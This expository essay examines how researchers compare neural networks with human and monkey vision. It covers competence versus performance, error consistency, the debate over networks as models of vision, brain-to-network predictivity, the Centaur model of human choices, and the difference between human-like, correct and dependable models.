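In another of Firestone's examples, standard networks tend to classify a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, but networks trained on repainted pictures, where texture does not help identify the object, learn to rely on shape. This shows that networks of this design can learn to use shape. Because the retrained network is a different network, its success does not show that the original had already learned to do so. Firestone therefore stretches the idea of competence in concluding that the original networks could have used shape and that their training did not require it.

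### When the failure remains

A fair comparison can also confirm a difference in ability. Chimpanzees raised among people don't learn to speak, but perhaps only because their vocal tracts can't produce the sounds. So in the 1970s, researchers tried to teach sign language to a chimpanzee called Nim Chimpsky. Nim learned some signs and short phrases but never the grammar, which made it much more likely that chimpanzees lack an ability needed for language.

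Firestone's example for machines is judging whether two simple shapes are the same. In a 2018 study, nine convolutional networks stayed at or near chance on this task, although they learned to tell whether two shapes touched or whether one enclosed the other. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was not significantly above chance after a million.

The usual excuses for a network's mistakes do not apply here. Giving the networks human limitations would not have helped them, because people did better even without the networks' advantages. People and networks chose between the same two answers, and nobody had tailored the shapes to people. Even ducklings and bees can learn tasks of this kind.

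The result shows only that these networks, trained in this way, could not do the task. As Firestone notes, *Five points to check* reports a different network that could solve such problems, though only by an inefficient brute-force method. In later experiments by Guillermo Puebla and Jeffrey Bowers, networks succeeded mainly on shapes that resembled those in their training. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that the networks needed far more examples than people and that what they learned did not transfer well, but not the broader claim that neural networks cannot judge sameness.

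Some failures of more recent models have persisted under similar checks. On the visual tasks by Zhang, Tao and colleagues, the models still did far worse than people even when they could reason more or write programs. This makes it more likely that those models, at least, lack the ability.

The distinction between competence and performance matters more to scientists than to users. A wrong answer to an easy question is still a simple mistake, even if the model could have answered correctly in another format. Knowing that the format caused the mistake helps developers fix the problem, but until they do, users get wrong answers.

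### Sharing errors without sharing a strategy

Shared errors are weak evidence of a shared strategy if they occur on items that are hard for everyone. Suppose 80 of 100 pictures are clear and 20 are so blurred that most of the information is gone. Two observers with completely different strategies each get 95% of the clear pictures and 30% of the blurred ones right, and their errors are unrelated within each group. On average, they are both right or both wrong on 84% of the pictures, compared with the 70% expected from their overall accuracy. Their error consistency is 0.46, about as high as between two people on the model-vs-human benchmark.

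If a researcher calculates error consistency separately for the clear and the blurred pictures, it is 0 in both groups. Comparing observers on items of similar difficulty can therefore remove much of this effect. Scoring each kind of distortion separately helps, but pictures with the same distortion still vary in difficulty.

Two systems can give identical answers and still work differently. Geirhos and colleagues illustrate this with Quicksort and Mergesort, two programs that sort a list. Quicksort picks one item and divides the rest into those that belong before it and those that belong after, while Mergesort sorts each half of the list and then merges the halves. Their output is always the same, so comparing their answers could not tell them apart, although measuring how long they take on different lists might.

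Two observers can use the same strategy and still have an error consistency of about zero, so Geirhos and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they write that zero implies different strategies. For example, two people who add columns of numbers in the same way, with random slips in 5% of the sums, will score about zero. A low score is better evidence of different strategies if observers repeat their own errors or share them with others of their kind. The people in the 2020 experiments shared errors with one another, so random slips can't explain why they shared so few with the networks, though the gap in accuracy explains part of it.

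Monkeys make similar errors but show signs of different processing. In *A battery of image classification challenges reveals shared and distinct object categorization*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained three monkeys to sort pictures by dragging them into one of two boxes on a touchscreen. In less than a week, the monkeys learned to separate animate from inanimate things with about 90% accuracy. They were nearly perfect on typical examples but did badly on unusual ones, such as a coiled snake or a roast chicken (which counted as inanimate).

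The monkeys' errors resembled human judgments, but networks trained only on images predicted the monkeys' performance better, while networks that had also learned from language predicted people's better. For example, a roast chicken might confuse a monkey because of its shape and make a person hesitate because it used to be alive. The study doesn't establish this particular explanation, but it shows why the same error can have different causes.

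To tell strategies apart, researchers need inputs on which the strategies lead to different answers. People are mostly right about ordinary pictures, so any accurate network would look human-like on them. *Distinguishing mirror from glass*, a study of how people recognise materials, used pictures that people consistently misjudge but that a network can identify correctly. Only an observer that works somewhat like a person should make these errors. Even a network optimised to match human answers did not reproduce the average human responses to these pictures as well as individual people did.

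### The dispute over networks as models of vision

The same problem is central to a long-running dispute in vision science. Many researchers have called deep neural networks the best current models of human vision because they recognise photographs and predict human errors and brain activity better than other models do. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, argue that these successes do not show a shared mechanism. For example, a digital clock perfectly predicts the time on a mechanical clock even though their mechanisms have almost nothing in common.

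The main worry is that a network may rely on a feature that merely accompanies the one people use. Suppose shape and texture indicate the same object in 99% of photographs. An observer who uses only shape and one who uses only texture will then give the same answer 99% of the time, but may disagree on every picture in the remaining 1%. The difference would hardly show in a test made of ordinary photographs.

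Experiments show that networks do learn such shortcuts. Researchers added a single pixel, barely visible to people, to each photograph at a position that depended on the photograph's category. Networks learned to classify the photographs by this pixel and largely ignored the objects.

Bowers and colleagues describe a further experiment in which networks of this kind appeared to resemble a monkey's brain. It used representational similarity analysis, which works as follows:

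1. Show the same pictures to the network and the monkey.
2. For each pair of pictures, measure how different the network's two responses are, and do the same for the monkey's neurons.
3. Correlate the two lists of differences. A high correlation means that the pictures that are similar for one are also similar for the other.

The researchers trained a network on photographs with small patches of pixels that identified the category. They placed the patches far apart for categories that produced very different responses in the monkey's brain. The network matched the monkey as well as networks trained on ordinary photographs did. This shows that a high score is possible without anything like human object recognition. It doesn't show that ordinary networks get their scores in the same way, because the researchers deliberately arranged the patches to produce the match.

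The brain benchmarks also had practical weaknesses. In 2022, Brain-Score's results for the inferotemporal cortex, the region involved in recognising objects, came from only three monkeys. One network ranked in the top ten on one test of an earlier visual region but outside the top 110 on another test of that region. Even untrained networks, which can't identify anything, often predicted brain activity fairly well.

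Bowers and colleagues want researchers to rely more on controlled experiments, which change one property of a picture at a time and test a specific hypothesis. They also point out that some older psychological models explain important experimental results but don't appear on the benchmarks, because they can't take photographs as input.

The article drew 29 published commentaries. In *Neither hype nor gloom do DNNs justice*, Wichmann, Kornblith and Geirhos (2023) agree that some claims about networks were exaggerated and that networks fail many psychological tests. But they regard these failures as describing networks at one point in time, since several earlier differences from people, such as the preference for texture, have shrunk in newer networks. They also ask why critics single out networks for failing tests that no other image-processing model passes. They argue that science needs both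 explanation and prediction, because "an explanation without prediction cannot be trusted".

Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue in *Deep neural networks are not a single hypothesis* that the failure of one network can't refute networks in general. Networks can in principle implement any computation, so they are more like a language for stating theories than a theory. This is a good answer to anyone who rejects all networks, but it also weakens the claim that "neural networks" are the best model of vision. If a network can implement any mechanism, only a claim about a particular network can be right or wrong.

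Other replies concerned what to do next. In *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, Linsley and Serre (2023) accept that networks use different features from people, such as the grass around a hare instead of its head. They blame the training data and objectives more than the networks' design, because training on features that people had marked brought networks closer to people. Schrimpf and other developers of Brain-Score objected that Bowers and colleagues dispute the leading models without offering a better one.

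Much of the disagreement comes from two meanings of "best". Networks have little competition as the best predictors of responses to any photograph, but an older model that can't process photographs may explain more controlled experiments. A deeper difficulty, which Lonnqvist, Bornet and colleagues (2021) identify in *A comparative biology approach to DNN modeling of vision*, is that it is often unclear which human functions a model has to reproduce. For example, a network that does not see a visual illusion has failed as a model only if it was supposed to reproduce that illusion.

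The warning about benchmarks holds even if neither side is right about the future of networks. Agreement with people on ordinary photographs is weak evidence about what a network will do when an image has the shape of one object and the texture of another.

### Predicting the network from the brain

Comparisons of brains and networks usually test whether a network's internal features can predict the activity of neurons. In *Reverse Predictivity*, Muzellec and Kar (2025) also tested whether neural activity can predict the network's features.

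Predicting neurons from a network's features can give very different results from predicting the features from the neurons. Suppose a network computes 100 features, and 40 of them correspond to something the neurons respond to. A researcher can predict the neurons well from those 40 and ignore the other 60. But a researcher who tries to predict the features from the neurons will succeed only for the 40, which shows that the other 60 have no counterpart in the recorded activity.

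York University's *Rethinking brain-like artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a study published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in March 2026. The researchers used 1,320 realistic pictures of ten kinds of object, including bears, cars and faces, and 300 in other styles, such as outlines and drawings. The networks predicted the monkeys' neurons fairly well, but the neurons predicted many of the networks' features less well.

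Incomplete recordings probably don't explain the whole mismatch. The researchers recorded only some of the neurons in one part of the brain, so the missing features might exist in other neurons. But comparisons between two monkeys have the same limitation, and in those comparisons the predictions worked about equally well in both directions.

The features without a counterpart may also matter less for human-like behaviour. In *Beyond One-Way Mapping* (2025), Muzellec and Kar report that the network units best matching the monkeys' neurons predicted both people's and monkeys' choices better than the worst-matching units did. This suggests that a network can have a fairly brain-like part as well as other parts that also affect its answers.

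Not every network shows a mismatch. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) also maps activity in both directions, using the kinds of mapping that work between animals, and the method separates models that match the brain from those that don't. Such tests give much better evidence about mechanisms than shared answers do, but they require access to a network's internal activity.

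### A language model trained on human choices

A similar dispute concerns Centaur, a model of human behavior. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, by Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues, introduced it in *Nature* in 2025. They trained Meta's language model Llama 3.1 further on more than ten million choices that over 60,000 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. In almost every experiment, Centaur predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than the psychological models designed for the task. Its predictions also remained accurate after some changes to the experiments, such as a new cover story.

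Critics, again including Jeffrey Bowers, argued that this does not make Centaur a model of the human mind. In a test of short-term memory, Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, while people typically manage about seven. Wei Liu and Nai Ding also removed or replaced the instructions and found that Centaur could still predict people's original choices in some tasks. Without the original instructions, Centaur must have used other patterns in the text.

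The memory result is the clearer sign of a difference in mechanism. If researchers followed Firestone's first proposal and limited how much text Centaur can use, it might forget digits as people do, but that limit would come from the researchers, not from anything Centaur had learned about human memory. Centaur may still be useful for predicting the results of experiments similar to those in its training data, because such predictions don't require it to work like a mind.

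### Valid features that people do not use

A network that relies on different features from people is not necessarily wrong. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, distinguishes four kinds of feature that a network could use to tell sweaters from shoes:

| Kind of feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Defines the class | The shape of a shoe |
| A good clue that people use | Shoelaces |
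| A good clue that people do not use | A fine texture typical of sweaters |
| An accident of the dataset | A background that happens to appear behind most of the shoes |

Networks learn more than accidents of their datasets. Developers often adapt a network trained for one task to another with little new data, which would not work if its features were useless elsewhere. There is also evidence that some features that make networks vulnerable to adversarial examples help them classify new natural pictures correctly. Freiesleben speculates that there are many more useful features that people don't use than features that they do.

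If so, many of the differences between networks and people are harmless or even helpful. A radiologist, for example, would welcome a reliable sign of disease that no doctor had noticed.

A valid feature can still cause a bad mistake when the network gives it too much weight. In Freiesleben's example, a network labels an image of a panda with added noise as a gibbon. Even if the noise resembles a gibbon's texture, the network should have given more weight to the animal's shape. Similarly, a texture typical of sweaters might indicate the right label for 99% of clothes and still lead a network to call a knitted slipper a sweater. Nearly everyone would recognise the slipper, so the error is a simple mistake.

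Freiesleben suggests that developers may sometimes want to make networks use the same features people use, for example in self-driving cars or where people need to understand a decision. One drawback is that the network may lose useful clues. It also doesn't guarantee correct answers, because those features sometimes mislead people, as they do in the pictures of mirrors and glass.

### Human-like, correct and dependable

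Researchers may want a model to be human-like, correct or dependable, and these aims need different evidence. Suppose people judge 100 pictures of mirrors and glass, and nearly everyone gets the same 20 wrong. A model that makes those same 20 errors and no others matches the usual human answer on every picture but is only 80% correct, while a model that makes no errors matches it on only 80% of the pictures. The first model would be better for studying human vision, and the second for sorting glass for recycling.

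Neither score shows whether the model keeps giving correct answers when someone repeats or rewords the question, or when the inputs become unusual. The model that got all 100 pictures right might fail on the next attempt or under different lighting.

| Aim | Evidence it needs | Result that is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| Human-like | Individual human answers to items that separate rival strategies, and controlled changes to those items | A good match with people on ordinary items |
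| Correct | Answers checked against the facts, or against near-unanimous human judgment where that settles the matter | The same errors as people |
| Dependable | Failure rates over repeated attempts and a stated range of inputs, including unusual ones | High average accuracy on one test |

When nearly everyone answers a question correctly and without effort, the human answer is also the correct answer. A model can therefore avoid simple mistakes without working as people do, just as Mergesort and Quicksort use different steps to produce the same sorted list.

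Knowing how a model works still helps in judging whether it is dependable. A developer who knows that a classifier relies on texture has an obvious reason to test it on pictures of knitted slippers before a customer submits one. A list of the classifier's past errors would include knitted slippers only if somebody had already tried them.
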